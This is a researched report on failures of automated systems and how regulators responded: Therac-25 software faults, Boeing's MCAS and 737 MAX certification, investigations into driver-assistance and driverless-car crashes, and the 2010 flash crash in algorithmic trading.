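A Therac-20 used for teaching at a university in Chicago then showed how much the missing interlocks mattered. Its fuses blew up to three times a week whenever a new class of students arrived, and the physicist Frank Borger traced this to the same editing fault. The fault had killed two people in Texas, but the Therac-20 had separate hardware that kept the beam off, so in Chicago it only blew fuses.

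A different software error caused the last Yakima overdose. Before each treatment, the software repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" when the counter was at zero.

### A slow correction

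A consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent turntable sensor in September 1985, and Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for one that November, but AECL did not install it.

After the Tyler accidents, AECL sent hospitals a letter advising them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts underneath. The FDA objected that the letter did not mention the defect or the hazard. In May 1986 it declared the machine defective and required AECL to submit a plan to correct it. The plan went through five revisions. AECL had not yet installed the changes it planned after Tyler when the final overdose occurred nine months later. According to an FDA report, an AECL manager said those changes would have prevented the overdose.

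In February 1987, US and Canadian regulators told AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine treatment. The final plan that July added the sensor, hardware to shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, and a longer list of software changes. An FDA official had written that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. The extra hardware limited the harm from faults that nobody had found.

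### MCAS

Boeing's 737 first received its type certificate in 1967. The MAX, the fourth generation, followed in 2017 under an amended certificate. Its larger, repositioned engines changed how the aeroplane handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

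The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes how Boeing expanded MCAS during development. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed. In flight tests, the aeroplane also behaved unacceptably close to a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that raised the maximum movement of the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation.

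The aeroplane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one. In 2015 a Boeing employee who carried out checks on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing delivered the aeroplane with that weakness.

Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS if it activated by mistake. FAA guidance for test flights, commonly used by applicants for certification, allowed one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, and Boeing assumed a pilot could overcome that much movement. If the pilot took a little over nine seconds to react, the stabiliser would move the full 2.5 degrees.

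Boeing had evidence that pilots might take more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of the MCAS flight-control software. One of its test pilots took that long in a 2012 simulator session and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

The technical review found no studies to support the four-second assumption. Unlike test pilots, airline pilots don't know which failure is coming. The three-second reaction time also dated from when crews constantly watched their autopilots, and according to the review, crews probably don't monitor more reliable systems as closely. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer even with failures they expected.

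### Avoiding simulator training

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator sessions, which are expensive. The House committee found that this goal affected the design. Managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a second, computed measure of airspeed, partly because it might have required simulator training.

At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function called speed trim. According to the meeting notes, emphasising it as new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, hours after the managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the crew manual, and the agency agreed. The FAA officials involved did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated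 the approval and the request.

### What the certification review left out

The technical review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, which covers a change and whatever it affects. MCAS did not alter the angle sensors or how they worked, so they counted as unchanged and unaffected. But the sensors could now affect MCAS, so a wrong reading that would once have given pilots a false warning could move the tail on the MAX. The technical review recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change".

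This finding applies well beyond Boeing. Adding autonomy often means connecting software to a sensor that engineers approved for showing information to a person, and a sensor good enough for a display may not be good enough for controlling a machine.

The review found three other weaknesses in how Boeing and the FAA assessed MCAS:

- **No human-factors tests.** Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to the requirement that crews can use flight-deck equipment safely, so nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with it.
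- **A generous probability calculation.** For a hazardous failure, the limit was 10⁻⁷. Boeing's assessment multiplied the chance of a system failure by 10⁻³, the assumed chance that the aeroplane would be in the relevant part of its flight range. A failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would then be enough, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. The reviewers thought that the 10⁻³ figure was for choosing test flights and did not belong in this calculation.
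- **Fragmented information.** Separate groups at the FAA each learned something about MCAS, but no one had a clear view of the whole function. The reviewers believed that FAA staff who had understood it would probably have demanded a special analysis.

The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. The review thought the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, though it did not consider delegation unsafe in itself. The House committee was harsher. Four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency, though not every failure to report it broke a rule. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they felt undue pressure.

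The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The House report blames concealment by Boeing and an FAA too close to the company, whereas the technical review concentrates on the process. The review's explanation is more troubling for other products, because an honest manufacturer following the same rule could also have overlooked the sensor.

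### The crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a replacement angle sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser with two switches. They did so and landed safely. In the maintenance log, the captain recorded several warnings but not that the crew had used the switches.

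A different crew flew the same aeroplane the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aeroplane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots on the first flight had corrected the failure, but the next crew never received the information that might have helped them.

Indonesian investigators found nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019), including design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019). They also told victims' families that MCAS relied too heavily on one sensor (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019). Both pilots had thousands of hours in 737s, though some commentators put more of the blame on them.

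The FAA first relied on pilots again, ordering operators in November 2018 to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a stabiliser that moves by itself. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aeroplane crashed within about six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The US and French accident investigators later objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, although they agreed MCAS had played a part.

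### Repairs to the aeroplane and the law

The FAA (2022), in its review for the aeroplane's return to service, listed three safety issues with MCAS itself: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing's new software compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020 and required simulator training for pilots.

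Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. The act requires manufacturers of airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. Manuals must describe these systems and explain what to do when they fail. The FAA must also approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. Together with the limits on delegation described earlier, these measures address most of what went wrong in the handling of MCAS.

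The FAA has carried out some of the wider reforms slowly:

- **Safety management.** A 2024 rule requires aircraft manufacturers to run a formal system for finding and controlling hazards. Existing manufacturers have until May 2027.
- **Safety assessments.** Another 2024 rule modernised the way manufacturers analyse combinations of failures. An advisory group had recommended the change in 2001, and the technical review described the guidance still in use for the MAX as "geriatric".
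- **The changed product rule.** The Act told the FAA to work with foreign authorities on revising it. The FAA's advisory committee on the rule was still making recommendations in 2026.

Congress later relaxed the Act's requirement that airliners certified after December 2022 have a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacks. Two further versions of the MAX were still uncertified by then, so Congress exempted them and required other safety improvements instead.

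### The safety record of automated airliners

Investigators wrote these reports because people had been hurt, and nobody writes an equivalent report about an autopilot upgrade that got a light review and then worked for 30 years. The two cases therefore show how a review can miss a dangerous function, but not how often this happens or whether a fuller review would have caught the problem. In *Medical Devices*, Leveson also notes that information on how AECL managed the Therac-25 software is only partial because no official investigation took place.

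The safety record of airliners as a whole is strong evidence that adding automation to existing products can be safe. According to Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the worldwide risk of dying on a passenger flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes.

Airbus sorts jets into four generations, from early models to those whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, and finds that each generation has a lower fatal accident rate than the one before. The comparison cannot separate the effect of automation from the effects of better engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training, which improved over the same decades. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result, because most of its own range belongs to the newest generation. But some of the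 gains are hard to explain without automation. For example, one system warns crews when they are about to fly into high ground, and is designed to prevent a type of accident that used to kill many people.

Several features of aviation probably made this progress possible:

- Critical systems usually have backups, so one faulty component cannot take control of the aeroplane.
- Two trained pilots know what the automation does and practise dealing with its failures in a simulator.
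- Independent investigators examine serious accidents and publish what they find, and crews can report smaller mistakes with some protection from punishment.
- Regulators can order a change to every aeroplane of a type, or ground them all.

MCAS lacked the first two of these protections. The others worked, but too late to save the passengers of the second aeroplane. The hospitals that used the Therac-25 had almost none of these protections until its users began sharing information and the FDA intervened.

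### Aircraft without a pilot on board

An aircraft designed to fly without a pilot on board has no earlier certificate to build on, and many existing standards assume a cockpit. In the United States, the FAA can treat such an aircraft as a special class. It writes safety criteria for that design, publishes them for comment, then requires the maker to show that the aircraft meets them. Matternet's M2 delivery drone received its type certificate this way in 2022, after test flights to demonstrate its reliability. A remote pilot is still responsible for the flight.

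China's aviation regulator wrote special conditions for the EHang EH216-S, a two-seat aircraft that carries passengers without a pilot, and certified it in October 2023.

With a new design, the regulator has to consider every part, including the sensors, in the role it will play, but has less experience to draw on when deciding which failures to test for. A new design also does not guarantee a strict review. In August 2025 the FAA proposed letting makers of many drones that fly beyond their operators' sight declare that their aircraft meet accepted industry standards instead of obtaining a type certificate.

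## Crash investigations of driver-assistance cars and driverless taxis

When a car with automation crashes in the United States, the NTSB may investigate why, and NHTSA may look for a defect shared by many vehicles. NHTSA begins with a preliminary evaluation and may upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which usually comes before a recall.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes that killed three people in early 2024. In each, the driver of a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways.

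| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (limit 45, in a work zone) |
| What the Ford hit | A Honda stopped in the centre lane | A Hyundai stopped in the left lane, pushing it into a stopped Toyota |
| Who died | The Honda's driver | The drivers of both stopped cars |
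| State of the Ford's driver | Distracted by the navigation screen; no sign of intoxication | Impaired by alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis; probably using a phone |

Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or swerved before impact, although an attentive driver would have had a chance to. The San Antonio road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. In Philadelphia, a driver could see about five seconds ahead at the Ford's speed, or nearly eight at the speed limit, although another car may have blocked part of the view. In both cases, the driver of a car ahead had already steered round the stopped vehicles, though the one in Philadelphia lost control and hit the barriers.

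### Why the cars did not brake

BlueCruise uses adaptive cruise control to keep its distance from the traffic ahead. According to the NTSB, Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is travelling faster than 65 mph; NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the threshold at 62 mph. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention this cut-off.

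Automatic emergency braking is a separate system and was switched on in both cars. It brakes only when the camera and radar data together indicate a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia the sensors registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, and confidence was too low for the car to brake. Ford told investigators it did not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stopped vehicle at night and at highway speed.

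Ford had therefore left drivers almost entirely responsible for avoiding a stopped car on a dark highway. Many drivers would assume their own car would brake for one, since it routinely slows for moving traffic.

From September 2029, a new federal standard should help by requiring most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle when traveling at up to 62 mph, and to apply the brakes at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In one study of rear-end collisions, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

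### How the monitoring camera missed the distraction

A camera on the steering column watches the driver's eyes. Ford's software gives a warning after five seconds of continuous looking away, but any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds normally restarts the count. In San Antonio, the driver's last five seconds went like this:

1. navigation screen, 1.4 seconds;
2. road, 0.4 seconds;
3. navigation screen, 1.6 seconds;
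4. road, 0.4 seconds;
5. navigation screen, 1 second;
6. road, 0.2 seconds, then impact.

The software classified the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It gave two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates cars for safety, has a stricter test for its top ratings. A car must warn a driver who has looked away for a total of ten seconds in any 30, and only a two-second look at the road restarts the count. The San Antonio driver's brief glances in the last five seconds would not have been long enough to restart it.

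The camera failed to flag the Philadelphia driver for a different reason. The software recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen for five seconds, but a photograph from the camera two seconds before impact shows the driver holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators asked another driver, seated in the same position in a similar car, to look at a phone held in the same place. The software classified him as looking at the windscreen every time.

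Alcohol clearly mattered in the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14–0.19%, around twice the legal limit of 0.08%. A test also found cannabis but could not show when the driver had used it. In *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*, Breana Noble reports that Ford called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents" and said the NTSB found no quality defects or equipment failures. Alcohol explains the San Antonio crash less well. The impaired driver was in the stopped Honda, and investigators could not establish why it had stopped. The Ford's driver appears to have been sober and knew the system, but still relied on it too much.

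Every earlier NTSB investigation of a Level 2 crash had also found that the driver was inattentive because they relied too much on the automation. In a survey the NTSB cites, 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving.

Two US organisations that rate driver assistance had scored Ford's BlueCruise favourably against its rivals, and the NTSB approved of Ford's decision to use a camera and to limit hands-free driving to suitable highways. But Ford let drivers switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise. The system's speed-limit function could be set to allow 20 mph over the limit, and the driver in the Philadelphia crash did not have to use it.

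### Missing data and late reports

The unit that should have stored BlueCruise's data and camera images recorded nothing about the San Antonio crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the cause, but police footage shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash. A separate unit in the monitoring system had saved data on the driver's glances. In the Philadelphia crash, the main unit worked but kept only two seconds of data from before the impact, too little to show when the car ahead had moved out of the way.

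Investigators could read these units only with help from Ford, which needed a special tool from a supplier. Without that help, the police could not have confirmed that BlueCruise was on. US rules require crash recorders to store basic data such as speed, but not data about driver assistance. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for 30 seconds before a crash.

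Ford learned of the first crash after two weeks, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the second after about a month, when the NTSB contacted the company. The cars sent Ford data wirelessly, but the data did not include whether the airbags had gone off.

Since 2021 a federal order has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, but a company can report only the crashes it knows about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Market share does not easily explain the difference, because more than half of new cars from other major manufacturers had Level 2 capability by the 2023 model year. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars transmitted.

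The NTSB concluded that crashes involving Level 2 systems are probably underreported. A carmaker that collects little data looks safer in the federal database than one that collects a lot, so a regulator searching for defects may focus on the wrong carmakers.

### What has changed since the BlueCruise crashes

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis of 129,222 vehicles. The agency found four more frontal collisions with slow or stopped vehicles or other stationary objects, two of them involving Ford models with a hands-on version of driver assistance. Owners had also complained that they had to brake hard because the cruise control did not react to a vehicle ahead. A database of serious crashes would not include these near misses.

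NHTSA still had three BlueCruise investigations open on 31 March 2026, 25 months after the San Antonio crash, according to David Shepardson of Reuters. Ford said it would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations, and it has already changed one design choice that the NTSB criticised. Noble reports that BlueCruise versions from 1.4 onwards work only if emergency braking is on. But Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version.

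In letters that April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring and speed control and to reply within 90 days. Both recommendations cover only new vehicles, so Ford could accept them without changing the cars already on the road.

The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require better crash data. It had made similar requests in 2017, after investigating the first fatal crash involving partial automation. NHTSA later planned to consider such a rule but dropped the plan in 2025.

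### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system. Tesla says the driver must be fully attentive at all times. NHTSA accepts that the driver is responsible but is investigating whether FSD makes the driver's job impossible in some situations.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.9 million Tesla vehicles, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (PE25012). The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most concerned cars that drove through red lights or entered a lane for oncoming traffic. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there.

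Some of the cars had stopped properly at a red light before driving into the junction. A driver waiting there has little reason to expect the car to move off, and may not be able to brake in time. NHTSA is therefore examining whether FSD gives enough warning of what it is about to do. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to assess, for every crash, whether an attentive driver could have prevented it. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports, and the investigation was still at the preliminary stage.

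The other investigation, EA26002, covers about 3.2 million vehicles and is further along. FSD relies on cameras alone, and sun glare, fog or dust can blind them. In 2021, Tesla added software meant to detect this and warn the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the software either failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only just before impact. FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

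NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, covering four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering nine crashes, one of them fatal. It was also looking at six more recent incidents. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this was the third FSD investigation running at the same time.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later and began working on an improved warning system the day after the report. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all the relevant crashes. NHTSA thinks some may have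 gone unreported as a result, so even Tesla, which has by far the most reports of any carmaker, may not have a full count.

Tesla did not immediately comment on the upgrade of NHTSA's probe, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026), but had said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data eliminated the problem with glare. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, NHTSA asked for evidence of that claim and for material on an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". According to the letter, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD's camera view was impaired or that they had to step in. The same weakness would be more serious in Tesla's Cybercab, whose certification NHTSA is auditing, because its passengers have no steering wheel or brake pedal.

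### Crashes in which the driver overrode the system

Not every crash linked to FSD is a failure of FSD. In July 2026, NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver in one fatal crash had overridden the system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). NHTSA was also investigating that crash.

In its visibility investigation, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it. This rule prevents a carmaker from excluding crashes in which the system switched off at the last moment, but it can also include crashes that a driver caused by taking over. Investigators need the car's recorded data to tell the two kinds of crash apart.

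A driver's own account is weaker evidence. In June 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Harris County, Texas, and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that a driver-assistance system was in use, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). That statement alone does not establish whether the driver or the software was controlling the car when it left the road.

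### Uber's test car in 2018

Uber was developing a driverless taxi when one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car was a modified Volvo, and its safety still depended on an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary.

The NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. It repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a junction.

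The software did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then waited another second before responding. Uber had added this delay because the system produced too many false alarms. The company had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Like Ford, Uber had limited automatic braking to avoid false alarms and relied on a person to respond to real dangers.

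The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the collision. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one months earlier, and its managers rarely checked recordings from the cameras inside the cars. The NTSB blamed the operator's inattention, but also Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight.

Uber stopped testing on public roads within a day of the crash, and eight days after the crash Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two employees in each car.

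### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver would probably have realised that she might be under the car, but nobody was inside the taxi to stop it from moving.

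The next day, Cruise met officials from California's DMV, which had issued its driverless permits. The DMV said that the video Cruise presented ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but had internet problems, and that they did not mention the dragging. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

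The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled all 950 of its vehicles to change how they behave after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports.

Noble reports that General Motors has since closed Cruise, its driverless taxi business, and moved Cruise's engineers to Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system that still depends on a human driver.

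### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has recalled its software several times, usually after installing a fix. In December 2023, two of its taxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. Both made the same mistake because they ran the same software, which wrongly predicted how the truck would move while a tow truck pulled it at an odd angle. Nobody was hurt. Waymo began installing a fix nine days later, finished in January and filed a recall of 444 vehicles in February.

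A longer-running problem involved gates and chains across roads. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. Waymo updated its fleet by the end of that year and formally recalled about 1,200 vehicles in May 2025.

The school-bus problem was more serious. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo taxi driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that its bus cameras had recorded 19 similar violations since the start of the school year.

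Waymo updated the software by 17 November and filed a recall of about 3,000 vehicles in December, but the Austin cameras kept recording violations. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo had declined. In January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation. The same month, a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA began investigating that collision too. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that the taxi had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph.

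Outsiders with cameras revealed the school-bus violations. A passenger looking at a phone may not notice that the taxi has passed a bus illegally. The operator has detailed recordings of every trip, but if the car's software does not recognise an event as a mistake, the operator may not know to look for it. By contrast, NHTSA received 62 complaints about FSD, many about errors that caused no crash.

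### How long each correction took

| Problem | Vehicles | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueCruise and stopped vehicles | 129,222 | NHTSA still investigating in March 2026 | 25 months since the San Antonio crash |
| Inattentive drivers using Tesla's Autopilot | About 2 million | Recall in December 2023 | 28 months from the start of NHTSA's investigation |
| FSD in poor visibility | About 3.2 million | NHTSA still investigating in July 2026 | 31 months since the fatal crash |
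| Uber's test crash | Its whole test fleet | Uber stopped testing; Arizona suspended permission | 1 day; 8 days |
| Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian | 950 | California suspended the permits; recall | 22 days; about 5 weeks |
| Waymo and the towed truck | 444 | Fix began; fix complete | 9 days; about a month |
| Waymo and school buses | About 3,000 | Fix installed, but violations continued | About 8 weeks from the Atlanta video |

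The starting points differ, and a company can act while an investigation is still open, as Tesla did with its visibility update. Still, the gap between weeks and years is too large for the choice of dates to explain.

### One operator or millions of owners

Installing the fix accounts for little of this gap, since Tesla delivered its Autopilot recall to about two million cars over the air. Reaching a decision takes longer because after a Level 2 crash there is always a driver who should have intervened, and NHTSA has to work out whether the system was defective or the driver careless. The operator of a driverless taxi can't blame a driver for the taxi's mistakes.

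Regulators can also stop a driverless taxi service more easily than a driver-assistance feature. California could suspend Cruise's permits, but BlueCruise and FSD need none, and a carmaker that disabled either would be taking away a feature its customers had paid for. Tesla's cars have different generations of hardware, and NHTSA has had to ask which of them can use the visibility update. A taxi company knows what each of its vehicles is running and can keep them in the depot.

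Part of the advantage comes from the fleet's small size. Suspending 950 taxis inconvenienced few people, but a regulator might hesitate to stop a fleet that a large city relied on. Correcting problems also depends on the operator's honesty, because the operator holds the recordings. Cruise's regulators initially lacked the most important information about what had happened.

A fleet operator is therefore much easier to stop than millions of private owners, but its software is not necessarily easier to repair. Autopilot's recall had the same problem as Waymo's school-bus fix. Crashes continued after the recall, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy had worked. Regulators could have acted faster with Waymo by keeping its taxis away from school buses until it had a repair that worked, but they did not.

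## Trading failures and the controls brokers must apply

NHTSA has to establish what is wrong with a driver-assistance system before it can order a recall. Financial regulators can act faster by requiring limits at the point where orders reach the market. These limits apply to every order, whether it comes from a person, an upgraded trading system or a standalone agent, and they can block a bad order before anyone knows what caused it.

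### How automated trading works

A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares rarely offers them all at once, because the price would drop. It gives the order to a program that sells the shares in small pieces over several hours. Market makers take the other side of these trades. They are firms whose programs constantly offer to buy and sell, and they earn the difference between the two prices. Arbitrage programs look for the same asset at different prices in two markets, then buy it in the cheaper market and sell it in the more expensive one, which keeps the prices close together.

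The UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Final Notice* (2024) on an error at Citigroup defines trading as algorithmic if a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. By that definition, finance used autonomous software daily long before anyone sold AI agents.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together, and their account in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) begins with one large order.

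An investment fund set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. From 2:32 p.m., the fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. The fund had set no minimum price or duration for the sale, and the program finished in about 20 minutes. When the fund made a similar sale earlier that year, it took price and time into account, and the sale lasted more than five hours.

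A volume target relies on heavy trading being a sign of plenty of buyers, which it was not that afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. If 10,000 contracts trade in a minute, the fund's program tries to sell about 900 in the next. If other programs trading the same contracts back and forth raise volume to 20,000, it tries to sell about 1,800, even though no new buyer has arrived.

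*Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) gives a simple model of how quickly volume can grow. Suppose market makers keep a fraction *q* of the futures they buy and pass on the risk of the rest by selling in the stock market, where other traders keep the same fraction and pass the rest back by selling futures. Each round trip then returns (1 − *q*)² of the amount that entered it to the futures market. If *q* is 10%, an initial 1,000 contracts lead to 810 more, then 656, then 531, adding almost 2,800 contracts after five round trips.

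Arbitrage programs spread the fall from futures to shares. Many firms' systems stopped automatically because prices had moved so far, and some market makers withdrew. With almost no genuine offers left, a few shares traded at one cent and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their levels minutes earlier.

By then the futures price had stopped falling and begun to rise. An automatic safeguard at the exchange had paused E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., and buyers came back after the pause.

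### Whether one order caused it

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected to the regulators blaming the fund. In the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, the fund made less than 5% of all sales, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising again. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports a similar finding by the data firm Nanex, which examined the fund's individual trades.

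These figures make it less likely that the program drove the final plunge. It may still have started the fall, because firms that had bought from the fund were also selling in those minutes. The program's share may have been below its 9% target because a program that follows the previous minute's volume lags when trading accelerates.

Other researchers explain the crash differently. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the regulators' trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, the finance professor Bart Zhou Yueshen describes research with Albert Menkveld which found that arbitrage between markets broke down shortly before prices collapsed. The fund was then selling to far fewer buyers. Yueshen and Menkveld estimate that its haste cost it between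 $98.6 million and $229.8 million, so a price limit would have protected both the fund and everyone else.

Yueshen still considers the true cause unknown. The five-second pause worked anyway.

### Pauses for single stocks

Within weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with exchanges on a way to pause trading in any stock whose price moved too far. The first version, from June 2010, stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

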